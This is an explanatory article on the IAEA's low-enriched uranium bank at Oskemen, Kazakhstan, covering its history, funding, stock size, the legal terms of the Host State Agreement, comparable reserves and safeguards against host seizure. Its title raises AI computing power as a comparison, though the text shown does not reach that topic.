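# The IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank in Kazakhstan, and Whether AI Computing Power Could Be Held the Same Way

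## What the fuel bank is and how it was set up

The IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank is a reserve of uranium for nuclear power stations, stored in sixty steel cylinders in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, a city in eastern Kazakhstan that many documents still call by its Russian name, Ust-Kamenogorsk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan hosts it. A country can apply to buy from the bank, which the IAEA calls a mechanism "of last resort", if its normal supply of reactor fuel breaks down and no other seller will step in.

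Kazakhstan houses a sensitive stock that the IAEA owns and keeps for other countries to use, which is an unusual arrangement. Whether anyone could hold AI computing power (the specialised chips and data centres on which AI models run) on similar terms depends on the details of how the fuel bank works.

### Enrichment and safeguards

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that splits readily enough to keep an ordinary power reactor running. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Enriched uranium with less than 20% U-235 counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), while weapons need roughly 90%. Power reactors mostly run on 3 to 5%, and the bank's stock goes up to a nominal 4.95%, according to the IAEA's *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) and how it is stored*.

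Enrichment plants work with gas, so the industry first combines uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature but turns to vapour with gentle heating. Fast-spinning centrifuges push the slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 outward, which leaves the gas nearer the middle richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects large numbers of them, each feeding the next.

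Enrichment can continue past 5%. Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the whole problem to the lack of any technological barrier between making reactor fuel and making bomb material. In natural uranium about one atom in 140 is U-235, and in fuel at 4.95% it is one in 20. To reach 4.95%, a plant removes roughly 120 other atoms for every U-235 atom it keeps. To go on to 90%, it has to remove only about 19 more. The industry measures this effort in separative work units. If a plant leaves 0.3% U-235 in its waste, making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units, and about 137 of them, or 70%, are needed to reach 4.95%. A country that can make its own reactor fuel therefore already has most of the means to make bomb material, whatever it intends.

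The IAEA, which governments founded in 1957, has to deal with this overlap. Its statutory aim, restated in *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025), is to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. It pursues the second part of this aim mainly through safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then visit, measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires one from every member that it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

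Safeguards can't guarantee that inspectors keep their access, even though they can reveal a problem. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped letting inspectors into them. Under its own guidelines, the IAEA should verify a stock of highly enriched uranium every month (Murphy, 2025, *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says*). Shafaq News reported that a year after the strikes, inspectors still could not account for Iran's stock, which would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

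It would be safer, then, if few countries enriched uranium. But a country that leaves enrichment to others has to trust a small number of suppliers. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel-supply assurances until 2012, listed the commercial enrichers as China, France, Russia, the United States and Urenco, a company with plants in Europe and America. The market is so concentrated that even the war in Ukraine did not quickly change it. Russia provided 37.9% of the enrichment services that power companies in the European Union bought in 2023, and the amount had risen from the year before, according to Euratom figures collected by the WISE Uranium Project.

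A government with one or two reactors and no enrichment plant may fear that a supplier will refuse an export licence over a dispute unrelated to nuclear power. It can also use that fear to justify enriching uranium itself. Iran complained that it had to enrich because nobody would guarantee it fuel on the open market, and the Iran Times described the bank as a direct response to that complaint. It is hard to know whether Iran was sincere, but a credible reserve would make it harder for another country to use the same argument.

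### From international ownership to a reserve

Early proposals went much further than a reserve. In 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department recommended that a United Nations authority own and control all uranium deposits and fissile material, so that no country would have a national programme to divert to weapons. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, took a version of the idea to the UN that June. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 was closer to today's fuel bank. He proposed that states give part of their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store the material and allocate it for peaceful uses, and he used the word "bank".

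The agency was founded four years later, without the bank. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s examined international backup supplies, regional fuel plants and shared plutonium stores, but none led to anything. Yudin mainly blames a lack of political will. Anton Khlopkov, a contributor to the same volume, adds that states could never agree on specific terms and were reluctant to give up the right to build their own plants.

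Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reopened the subject in 2003. He wanted a new approach to enrichment and to plutonium separation, the other route to a bomb, that would guarantee fuel to civilian users while limiting the number of new plants. About a dozen proposals followed within four years, from governments, companies and one private organisation. While the bank was still raising money, the IAEA reported that ElBaradei's ideal was to start with a fuel bank and then bring all new enrichment under multilateral control. Governments have set up the bank but have not brought all new enrichment under multilateral control.

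The private organisation was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit whose co-chairmen were the former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner. On 19 September 2006, in Vienna, Nunn offered the IAEA $50 million for a stockpile (NTI, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Commits $50 Million to Create IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank*, 2006). The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million, or LEU of the same value, and on the IAEA taking the decisions needed to set up the reserve.

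NTI gave governments two years, until September 2008, to find the $100 million. They needed longer, so shortly before the deadline NTI extended it to September 2009. Emirates 24/7's *UAE donates $10m to fuel bank* reports that the IAEA requested the extension. In the table, the dates of the main commitments come from NTI's fact sheet *IAEA LEU Bank*, and the sums come from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*.

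| Donor | Date of commitment | Sum the IAEA received |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (Warren Buffett) | September 2006 | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $49.54 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | €22.8 million (of up to €24.4 million) |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

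Kazakhstan later gave $400,000 on top of hosting the bank, and the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, gave €10,000. Before Kuwait's pledge, governments had promised about $96.5 million, just short of the target, counting the EU's pledge as about $32 million at the exchange rate of the time. Kuwait's pledge raised this to about $106.5 million in time for the deadline. With Buffett's money, the fund totaled roughly $157 million, the figure NTI announced that month. Later documents put the total at $150 million, probably because the EU paid slightly less than it had pledged and the euro fell against the dollar.

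The IAEA met the second condition on 3 December 2010, when its Board of Governors, the 35-member body that makes its main decisions, approved the bank with no votes against and six abstentions. The approval released Buffett's $50 million, more than four years after the offer.

### Thirteen years from offer to full stock

The Board had approved the bank without choosing a location. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had been volunteering since 2009 and made a formal offer in July 2011, when the IAEA asked for expressions of interest. Negotiating the Host State Agreement, the treaty that governs the bank, then took nearly three and a half years. Rauf calls the talks "unduly protracted" and blames inexperience on both sides as well as the IAEA's own demands. He is a former IAEA insider who is critical of the agency, but the dates support him on the delay. The original plan was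 for the bank to be working by the end of 2014, and the two parties did not sign the agreement until 27 August 2015.

On 29 August 2017 Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, opened the storage building, a high-security warehouse of 880 square metres. The warehouse was empty, as a photo caption in World Nuclear News' *Fuel bank site inaugurated* (2017) noted, and the IAEA had not yet signed a contract to buy any uranium. Many accounts still date the bank from that ceremony, among them Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Fuel Bank Established* (2017).

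The IAEA agreed in 2018 to buy the uranium from two suppliers: Orano, the French nuclear company, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium producer. World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* reports that the agency withheld the prices to avoid disturbing the uranium market. Orano's 32 cylinders travelled for more than four weeks, by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Oskemen. They arrived on 17 October 2019, and the bank was formally established with that delivery, as the IAEA (2019) announced the same day. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders, which completed the stock on 10 December, held uranium mined in Kazakhstan but enriched in Russia. The bank was meant to guard against political interruptions of supply, but it relied on Russia to enrich nearly half its stock and on Russian railways to transport the rest.

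Kazakhstan seems content to be a host. In May 2026 it signalled that it would also be willing to take Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Financial Times (Dawn, *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). Looking after that material would be very different from looking after the bank's fuel, which is enriched to only 4.95%.

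The IAEA's estimates of how long the $150 million will last have changed. When the parties signed in 2015, the agency said the donations would pay for the bank's first ten years of operation. That figure may have come from the Host State Agreement, which also had a ten-year term. In October 2019 the agency said 20 years, and in December of that year the IAEA (2019) said "at least 20 years". The later estimate is better because by 2019 the agency had built the warehouse and knew what it had agreed to pay for the uranium. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, published in the agency's magazine in December 2021, gives the most precise estimate, with the pledges covering the set-up and the estimated running costs until 2036. That is 17 years after the first delivery, so the 20 years must be counted from around when the building opened.

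The running costs make this believable. In 2024 the bank's fund had expenses of €0.7 million and revenue of €0.6 million, while the agency as a whole spent €748 million. Rauf expected the uranium, with its cylinders and protective packaging, to cost at least $130 million. If he was about right, about $20 million was left for everything else, and even half of that would last well over a decade at the 2024 rate. Storage costs little because LEU does not deteriorate, and the cylinders mainly need guarding, inspection and periodic recertification for transport.

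### How much uranium it is

Accounts of the bank all give its size as 90 tonnes, but they differ on what that weight includes. The IAEA's overview page lists 90 tonnes of "low enriched uranium hexafluoride" (UF6). Most other documents say 90 tonnes of LEU, which could mean the uranium alone or the compound. The difference is large because about a third of the weight of UF6 is fluorine. A uranium atom weighs about 238 units and a fluorine atom 19, so uranium's share is 238 / (238 + 6 × 19), or 67.6%.

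The cylinders settle the matter. They are of the standard type for enriched UF6, known as the 30B, a steel drum about two metres long and three-quarters of a metre across. The most UF6 that a 30B may hold is 2,275 kg according to WNTI (2021), the transport institute among the donors; the US Department of Energy (2015) has 2,279 kg. So for a full cylinder:

- 2,275 kg of UF6 × 0.676 = about 1,540 kg of uranium
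- 60 cylinders × 1,540 kg = about 92 tonnes of uranium
- 60 cylinders × 2,275 kg = about 137 tonnes of UF6

The bank's 90 tonnes must be the weight of the uranium, not the UF6, because the IAEA received sixty full cylinders and 90 tonnes of UF6 would fit into forty. Each cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, and the UF6 weighs about 133 tonnes in total. Rauf's article mistakenly gives a cylinder's capacity as "about 62 kilograms" of uranium, which would make the whole bank smaller than four tonnes. That figure is closer to the weight of the U-235 alone, about 76 kg in a full cylinder at 4.95% enrichment. Russia's own guaranteed reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, is a little smaller than the bank, because its 120 tonnes are tonnes of UF6 and contain about 81 tonnes of uranium.

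What 90 tonnes will do is easier to agree on. Jawerth puts it at one complete fuel load for a typical reactor of 1,000 megawatts, or three reloads, since operators replace only part of the core at a time. (On that basis a reload takes about twenty cylinders. The 32 in the first shipment, which the IAEA described as enough for one, would have left a dozen over.)

The agency also says the bank could power a large city for three years, a figure it used in its 2015 announcement. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity gives off about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and a tonne of modern fuel yields very roughly 45,000 megawatt-days of heat before it is spent. Ninety tonnes would therefore keep the reactor at full power for about 1,350 days, or a little under four years, so three years is a fair figure for a city that uses 1,000 megawatts around the clock. Fuel makers can dilute the bank's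 uranium, which is enriched to 4.95%, to suit reactors that need less, so it can become fuel for any power reactor now running, as Nuclear Engineering International explains.

But the city has one reactor, and the world had about 440 in 2021. Rauf counted more than 380 reloads a year on the commercial market, compared with the three the bank holds. He saw the bank's small size as an advantage, because it cannot distort the market it is meant to back up. Its size also limits the emergencies it can handle. Making 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95% takes around 640,000 separative work units, if the plant again leaves 0.3% in its waste. Russia sold power companies in the European Union about 4.6 million units in 2023. If that trade stopped overnight, the bank could replace it for about seven weeks. For a country with a single large reactor and a hostile supplier, the bank's sixty cylinders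 would last three years or more.

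## Who owns, holds and runs the uranium

The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, which is stored in sixty cylinders. Kazakhstan is responsible under its own law for safety, physical security and safeguards. The Ulba plant looks after the cylinders from day to day, under a contract with the IAEA and a Kazakh licence. When the Board of Governors approved the arrangement in June 2015, the IAEA described the bank as "owned and controlled by the IAEA but operated by Kazakhstan", without distinguishing the Kazakh state from the plant. That distinction would matter a great deal if, for example, the plant went bankrupt.

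The terms are in the Host State Agreement, which took effect on 31 January 2017. The parties signed it in English, Russian and Kazakh, and the English text prevails if the versions differ. The full text is in *INFCIRC/916* (2017), a circular the IAEA sent to its members that April.

### The owner, the host and the plant

In the agreement, "bank" means the uranium, up to sixty full cylinders of the 30B type or a later model. Kazakhstan provides a separate storage building on Ulba's site for the IAEA's exclusive use. Moving the bank would mean moving only the cylinders.

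The IAEA alone owns the uranium. The donors who paid for it have no share, and NTI never asked for one. Its 2006 offer left the stockpile's structure, location and conditions for access to the IAEA and its member states, according to Zoryana Vovchok, an IAEA policy officer who wrote the legal study in Yudin's volume. Under Article VI, however, the IAEA may not sell, lend or otherwise transfer its tax-exempt property inside Kazakhstan without Kazakhstan's consent. The rule is probably meant to keep duty-free goods off the local market, but as written it also covers the uranium, so a sale that took effect on Kazakh soil would need that consent.

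The IAEA's ownership of the uranium did not make the storehouse extraterritorial. Writing before the IAEA had chosen a host, Vovchok thought the bank would most likely have extraterritorial status like the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where IAEA regulations override conflicting Austrian law, though she wondered whether that was necessary or practical. Kazakhstan accepts the IAEA's jurisdiction over any office the agency opens in the country, but over the uranium it recognises only the IAEA's control and legal possession. Kazakh law applies to the bank except where the agreement provides otherwise, and the most important exception is the uranium's immunity from seizure.

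The IAEA could hardly have guarded the cylinders itself, because it has inspectors but no police force and, as Vovchok points out, physical protection has always been a job for states. Yet the plan that the Board approved in 2010 made the agency responsible for "storing and protecting materials in its possession". It meets that responsibility through Article XIV of its agreement with Kazakhstan, which puts the Kazakh authorities in charge of safety and security at the bank and the storehouse. They must apply the IAEA's current safety requirements and nuclear security recommendations, changing Kazakh law if necessary. When the IAEA revises these standards, Kazakhstan's duties change without a new treaty. Kazakhstan may substitute equivalent measures of its own only for the more detailed guides. The IAEA can send missions to check compliance, in consultation with Kazakhstan, and can install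 monitoring equipment, but doing so does not make it responsible for security.

Under safeguards, Kazakhstan has to account to the IAEA for the bank's uranium, even though the IAEA owns it. The storehouse counts for this purpose as a facility separate from the rest of the Ulba plant, which should let inspectors account for the bank's uranium without having to distinguish it from the plant's own material.

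Ulba does the hands-on work of receiving, loading and unloading the cylinders, weighing them, taking samples, keeping the nuclear accounts and preparing shipments. Vovchok reports that the IAEA's staff had advised putting the bank at an existing enrichment or fuel plant because such a plant can empty and refill cylinders. If a cylinder deteriorated badly, workers would have to transfer its contents to another. Ulba had been handling nuclear material for more than sixty years when the Board approved the arrangement.

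Several contracts connect the plant to the IAEA, which owns the uranium. On the day the parties signed the Host State Agreement in August 2015, the IAEA also signed an agreement with Kazakhstan's energy ministry on physically establishing the bank, and another on technical services, as The Astana Times reported in *Kazakhstan, IAEA Sign Milestone Agreements for Kazakhstan to Host LEU Bank* (2015). The IAEA also has an agreement with Ulba itself, which is selling it a service. The IAEA's project executive and Ulba's sales director signed that agreement in Vienna on 27 May 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel 'bank' on target for September 2017 launch*.

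However, the Kazakh state controls Ulba through Kazatomprom, the state uranium company, which owns a majority of the plant. The state also licenses and inspects it.

### What each side pays

The agreement runs for ten years, and Kazakhstan charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. Under Article II, Kazakhstan pays for everything directly connected with storing the uranium, including electricity, heating, offices and the staff that it or its companies provide. The IAEA bought the uranium and pays for equipment, surveillance, any special cylinder inspections it requests, and its own staff. It also pays to transport uranium into and out of Kazakhstan, move cylinders around Ulba's site, and sample and analyse their contents.

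Kazakhstan bears part of the bank's cost, and that part does not appear in the IAEA's accounts. This helps to explain why the bank's fund spent only €0.7 million in 2024, and it makes the donors' money last longer.

Kazakhstan also makes smaller concessions, such as refunding the IAEA's value-added tax at least once a year, as it does for embassies. If the power, water or telephone service fails or looks likely to fail, the authorities must give the IAEA's needs the same priority as those of essential government bodies. A power cut wouldn't harm the cylinders, but it might stop the cameras that monitor them.

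The agreement also sets out who pays to move the bank. For a move within Kazakhstan, the side that asks for it pays. If the bank has to leave the country because one side broke the agreement, that side pays. If the agreement expires or both sides decide to end it, the IAEA pays. Kazakhstan could therefore let the agreement expire without paying anything towards moving the sixty cylinders.

The IAEA pays rent of one euro a year, so its landlord has little financial reason to keep it as a tenant. Kazakhstan had offered to bear costs as early as 2009 or 2010, when it was the only volunteer, and its reasons for hosting the bank seem to be mainly political. The arrangement is therefore cheap for the IAEA, but the IAEA could not put much pressure on Kazakhstan by threatening to move the bank.

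### If a cylinder leaks

Leaking UF6 is more dangerous as a chemical than as a source of radiation. It reacts with moisture in the air and gives off hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. Suppose an Ulba worker drops a cylinder while loading it, the cylinder splits and the gas injures people nearby. They might reasonably want to sue the IAEA, which owns the uranium, Ulba, which employs the worker, or Kazakhstan, where the site is.

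Article XVI of the IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan treats nuclear damage separately, placing it under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, as amended by a later protocol. Under the convention, the operator of a nuclear installation pays for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong, and victims cannot normally sue anyone else, including the owner of the material. For the bank, Ulba is the operator and Kazakhstan is the state where the installation is located. If Kazakhstan withdraws from the protocol, it must still apply the protocol's rules to the bank. Vovchok had expected the IAEA to insist only on the original 1963 convention, so the parties went further than she predicted.

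For other kinds of damage, each side is liable for the conduct of its own people. Kazakhstan is liable for what its officials and companies, including Ulba, do or fail to do, and must defend the IAEA against any resulting claim at its own expense. It must also carry insurance that covers the IAEA, and the insurer must give up any right to recover claim payments from the agency. If the insurance doesn't cover the full amount Kazakhstan is liable for, Kazakhstan owes the rest.

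So Ulba or Kazakhstan would pay the people injured by the dropped cylinder, whether a court treated their injuries as nuclear damage or as an ordinary industrial accident. The IAEA would pay for ordinary damage caused by its own staff or experts, such as a car crash, and it has to insure itself against that. If its staff caused nuclear damage, the operator would still be liable. The IAEA has therefore passed on almost all the liability that might come with the hazardous UF6 it owns, about 133 tonnes.

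### If Ulba goes bankrupt or loses its licence

The division of roles would be harder to follow if Kazakhstan's nuclear regulator withdrew Ulba's licence after an accident elsewhere on the site, or if Ulba's creditors forced it into bankruptcy.

If the operator failed, Kazakhstan would have to act first. It must tell the IAEA without delay about any change to the licence that could affect the bank. Article II requires it to provide a licensed operator at all times, and the agreement contains no grace period or exception for bankruptcy or regulatory trouble. If the operator ceases to exist or cannot do its work, Article XVII requires Kazakhstan to make sure that someone carries out all the operator's duties under the technical agreement. The IAEA has no duty to find a replacement or to run the store in the meantime.

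Kazakhstan could not choose another company on its own, because changes to the operator that might affect the bank need prior consent from both Kazakhstan and the IAEA. Either could reject the other's choice. The IAEA could, for example, turn down a firm that had never handled UF6. The new operator would need a Kazakh licence, qualified staff and its own contract with the IAEA. It would probably be quickest to keep the same workers under a new legal entity, since few other sites in the country are likely to have the right equipment.

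Ulba's creditors would have no claim on the uranium, because Ulba never owned it. But the storehouse stands on Ulba's site, and anyone who bought the site from a liquidator might want to use the building or charge a market rent for it. Kazakhstan would have to settle that with the buyer, because it has promised the IAEA exclusive use of a properly maintained storehouse for one euro a year.

If no solution could be found at Ulba, the parties could agree to move the cylinders elsewhere in Kazakhstan. The side that asks for a move pays for it, so if the IAEA asked, it would seem to have to pay, even though the problem began with a Kazakh company. But it could argue that Article XVI makes Kazakhstan bear the costs of its companies' failures. Arbitrators might have to decide which rule prevails.

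The uranium would be in little danger during such a dispute, because LEU stores well and the cylinders need little attention. But nobody could lawfully load a cylinder for a customer until there was a licensed operator, and the IAEA cannot issue a Kazakh licence. Kazakhstan cannot use its regulator's decision as an excuse, since its promise to provide a licensed operator is a treaty obligation. However, it would depend on that same regulator to license one.

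### Reserves and guarantees that resemble the bank

Several other schemes either promise fuel to countries that lose their supplier or set uranium aside in case of a shortage, and they are easy to confuse with the bank. They differ most in who owns the uranium and who can refuse to hand it over.

| Scheme | What there is | Who owns the uranium | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Oskemen | Up to 60 cylinders, about 90 tonnes of uranium | The IAEA | The Director General; Kazakhstan only by breaking the treaty |
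| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes of UF6, about 81 tonnes of uranium | Russia, until handover at St Petersburg | The Director General; Russia only by breaking its agreement |
| British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No stock, only a promise about an existing contract | Supplier or buyer, as their contract provides | The supplier's government, on agreed grounds |
| American reserve | A national stock of LEU | The United States | The US government |
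| Kazakhstan's planned reserve | At least 150,000 tonnes by 2050, much of it perhaps still underground | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

The Russian reserve is the arrangement most similar to the bank. Its UF6 is enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at 4.95%. It is kept in a store run by the International Uranium Enrichment Center, a Russian-controlled company in which Kazakhstan has held a 10% stake. Khlopkov describes the release procedure in Yudin's volume. A country that has lost its supply applies to the IAEA and, if the Director General accepts the request, signs an agreement on how it will use the uranium. The Director General then notifies Russia, which must deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg and promptly issue every licence needed to move and export it. At the port, ownership passes from Russia to the IAEA and almost immediately from the IAEA to the buyer.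 Russia receives the market price the same day.

The Director General needs no prior approval from the Board, whose members might include the government that cut off the applicant's supply. *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey, 2010) quotes Russia's ambassador to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, who promised that "no one can interfere with this process". The rules support that promise, but Russia could still interfere in practice because it owns the uranium, stores it and has to carry it across the country before anyone else has any claim to it.

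Khlopkov explains that the IAEA itself insisted on taking ownership of the Angarsk uranium only at the port, because it did not want to be liable for an accident on the way there. Under the Angarsk agreement, the owner of the uranium pays for any damage if the Vienna Convention does not apply. In Kazakhstan, the IAEA owns the uranium but has its host carry the liability.

The IAEA has a stronger position in Kazakhstan than it does with Russia's reserve at Angarsk. If Kazakhstan refused to release the cylinders, the IAEA could demand its own property back and, if talks failed, take the dispute to binding arbitration. If Russia refused, the IAEA could object only that Russia had broken a promise, and the Angarsk agreement provides only for consultations. Either side can also end that agreement on a year's notice, and Russia would keep the uranium. A country in a dispute with Russia could not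 rely much on that reserve.

Russian ownership did make the reserve quicker to set up. Russia told the IAEA of its plan in June 2007, and the agreement was in force by January 2011, while the bank took thirteen years from NTI's offer to its last cylinder. Russia already had the uranium, worth about $300 million in early 2011, and a place to store it. It spent about $1 million on the store and pays for safeguards and the running costs, the latter of which Khlopkov puts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia can choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA, and the two sides agreed on the store alone, leaving out the enrichment plant next to it. Vovchok notes that the IAEA could not copy any of this for its own bank, because it would be storing its own uranium in another country, at a plant it did not own.

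The British-led scheme contains no uranium. Britain first proposed it in 2007 as "enrichment bonds" and later renamed it the Nuclear Fuel Assurance. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative of the United Kingdom* (2011) sets out the final version, which EU states, Russia and the United States backed. The scheme addresses the fear that a government will cancel an export licence over an unrelated dispute. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary commercial contract for enrichment. The supplier's government promises not to interrupt that contract, and the parties attach the export licence to the agreement.

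The promise has large gaps. The supplier's government gives it only "so far as it is able", and may still suspend the licence if its international obligations or published export rules require it to. The model agreement does not limit those rules to the version in force at signing, so a government could arguably tighten them later and suspend the licence under the new version. The agreement lasts at most three years, while a reactor runs for decades. If the government suspends the licence on a permitted ground, it may also ask for the return of uranium already supplied.

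Joining the scheme also creates a new way to lose supply. If the Director General can no longer confirm that the buyer meets the scheme's safeguards conditions, the licence must be suspended until he or she can. Without the agreement, the supplier's government could have used its own judgement. But the scheme costs almost nothing, can cover as much fuel as the contract does, and might prevent an interruption that the bank could only make up for afterwards. The IAEA's 2007 plan for fuel assurance placed such promises between the ordinary market and a physical reserve, so a country could use both the scheme and the bank.

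The US government set up its own reserve in 2011 with about 230 tonnes of LEU that it had made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. The reserve is larger than the bank and Angarsk combined, but it is a national stock, and the IAEA has no say in who receives fuel from it.

Kazakhstan also wants a uranium reserve of its own. *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in an address in late October 2026, backed the idea of a state reserve to supply the country's planned nuclear power stations for a century. The head of the country's atomic energy agency spoke of at least 150,000 tonnes by 2050, nearly six times what Kazakhstan mined in 2025. The reserve would range from deposits left in the ground to stored natural uranium and finished fuel, though officials are still working out the concept.

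The tonnages are not directly comparable, because the bank's uranium is already enriched. Producing its 90 tonnes took roughly 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, if the plant left 0.3% U-235 in the waste. Measured as natural uranium, the planned reserve would be about 150 times as large. It would belong to Kazakhstan and supply Kazakhstan's reactors, with no IAEA involvement. The reserve alone would not end the country's dependence on foreign enrichers, who would still have to process the uranium before it could become reactor fuel. Kazakhstan hopes to start its first new reactor in 2034. After that, it could apply to buy from the bank it hosts. If the sale took place on Kazakh soil, Kazakhstan would first have to consent to it.

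## What would stop the host from seizing it

Kazakhstan could fail the bank in two ways. One is denial, which means refusing to release the uranium to the IAEA or a customer country, whether or not Kazakhstan has any use for it. The other is appropriation, which means taking the uranium to sell it, burn it in a reactor or enrich it further.

Withholding the uranium would be far easier for Kazakhstan than taking it for use or sale. The cylinders are already on Kazakh soil, inside a plant that the state controls, so the government would only have to refuse to let them leave. To appropriate them, it would also need a buyer, a reactor or an enrichment plant. For the customer, the two have much the same effect. A country applies to the bank because its reactor is running out of fuel, and knowing that the cylinders are still in Oskemen doesn't help it.

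### What Kazakhstan has promised

Under Article IV of the Host State Agreement, Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the IAEA's property, or interfere with it in any other way. The ban applies to executive, administrative, judicial and legislative action, so a ministry may not commandeer the cylinders in an energy crisis and parliament may not nationalise them. According to the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the French edition of the agreement, the protection applies wherever the property is and whoever is holding it, so it covers a cylinder on an Ulba lorry as well as one in the store.

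Kazakh courts cannot hear a case against the IAEA unless the agency waives its immunity, and a waiver never extends to enforcing a judgment. If the IAEA agreed to let a Kazakh contractor sue it over an unpaid bill, the contractor could win the case but would have no right to seize a cylinder of uranium as payment.

Kazakhstan had also joined an older, general treaty on the IAEA's privileges and immunities, which the preamble of the Host State Agreement cites. That treaty protects the agency's property in similar terms and does not depend on the bank. If the Host State Agreement lapsed while cylinders were in the store, Kazakhstan would still have no right to take them.

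These clauses deal mainly with appropriation. The promise most relevant to denial is in Article II, where Kazakhstan agrees not to obstruct or restrict the storage and movement of the bank's property, and to finish the paperwork for moving uranium in or out as quickly as possible. But the IAEA must give Kazakhstan advance notice of what it is exporting and how, and shipments must comply with Kazakh rules on nuclear safety and security.

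Any host would reasonably want both conditions, but they would also give a government that wanted to block a sale its best excuse. A customs official could query the codes on the IAEA's list, which has to be in Russian, or the nuclear regulator could find a fault with a cylinder and hold the shipment until someone fixed it. Either objection might be genuine, so the IAEA would struggle to prove bad faith before the delay had done its damage. A host that seized the uranium would have no such excuse, because no safety rule entitles it to use somebody else's material.

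### Who may go in, and who is watching

The bank is "inviolable" under Article IV. No Kazakh official, plant worker or anyone else may enter it without the Director General's consent, except in three cases:

- Kazakh regulators may enter to carry out the inspections that Article XIV requires of them.
- Ulba's staff may enter to do the work in their contract with the IAEA.
- Kazakhstan may enter in an emergency or danger, or under the threat of one, if it has to act urgently.

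Kazakhstan must make sure that Ulba logs every such entry and reports it to the IAEA as soon as possible. It may not let people into the storehouse for any other reason, and nobody may use the building for anything except the bank.

The emergency exception is the loosest of the three because the agreement does not specify who decides whether there is an emergency, so a government could use a fire in the next building as a pretext to enter. But the exception only permits entry. A fire crew could move a cylinder out of danger, but the IAEA would still own it and could demand it back, because the ban on requisition and confiscation has no emergency clause.

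The log is useful for ordinary visits but would be little help in a seizure, because the people keeping it work for a company that the Kazakh state controls. The IAEA therefore has the right to put its own locks and seals on its property and to install its own monitoring equipment. Article XIV lists what the equipment is for, including natural hazards, sabotage and "forcible seizure", in the text published with the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). The negotiators provided for the IAEA to find out about a seizure, but left Kazakhstan responsible for preventing one.

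A seal likewise shows that somebody has opened a valve or a door, but it can't stop a person with bolt cutters. The IAEA's staff may visit the bank at any time, although Kazakhstan may send an escort with them. Kazakhstan must issue their visas quickly and free of charge, and may not use their official work as grounds to refuse them entry. The IAEA may also use codes, and its official communications are immune from interception. It could therefore legally send camera images to Vienna without the host reading them, although the agreement does not require it to.

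The IAEA has no guards at the site. Under Article XIII the Kazakh authorities police the perimeter and must send enough officers to keep order if the Director General asks. An IAEA team of three staff and three outside experts reviewed the bank's safety and physical security in September 2025, with the Kazakh National Guard taking part. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that the team found all the necessary measures in place and suggested some improvements. This is the plant's own account of its inspection, though it quotes the team's leader as being pleased. Such a review looks at accidents, theft and sabotage, and the measures it checks would not protect the cylinders if the government ordered its own guards to remove them.

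### Renewal and early termination

A Kazakh government that only wanted to get rid of the bank could let the agreement expire without seizing anything.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either side gives written notice against renewal at least a year before the term ends. That deadline passed at the end of January 2026. Neither side appears to have given notice or proposed new terms, and both have since acted as though the bank is staying. In May 2026 they signed a plan for cooperation until 2036 (Interfax, *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036*, 2026). In September a senior Kazakh official told the IAEA's General Conference that the bank was part of his country's contribution to fuel security (Omirgazy, *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference*,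 2026).

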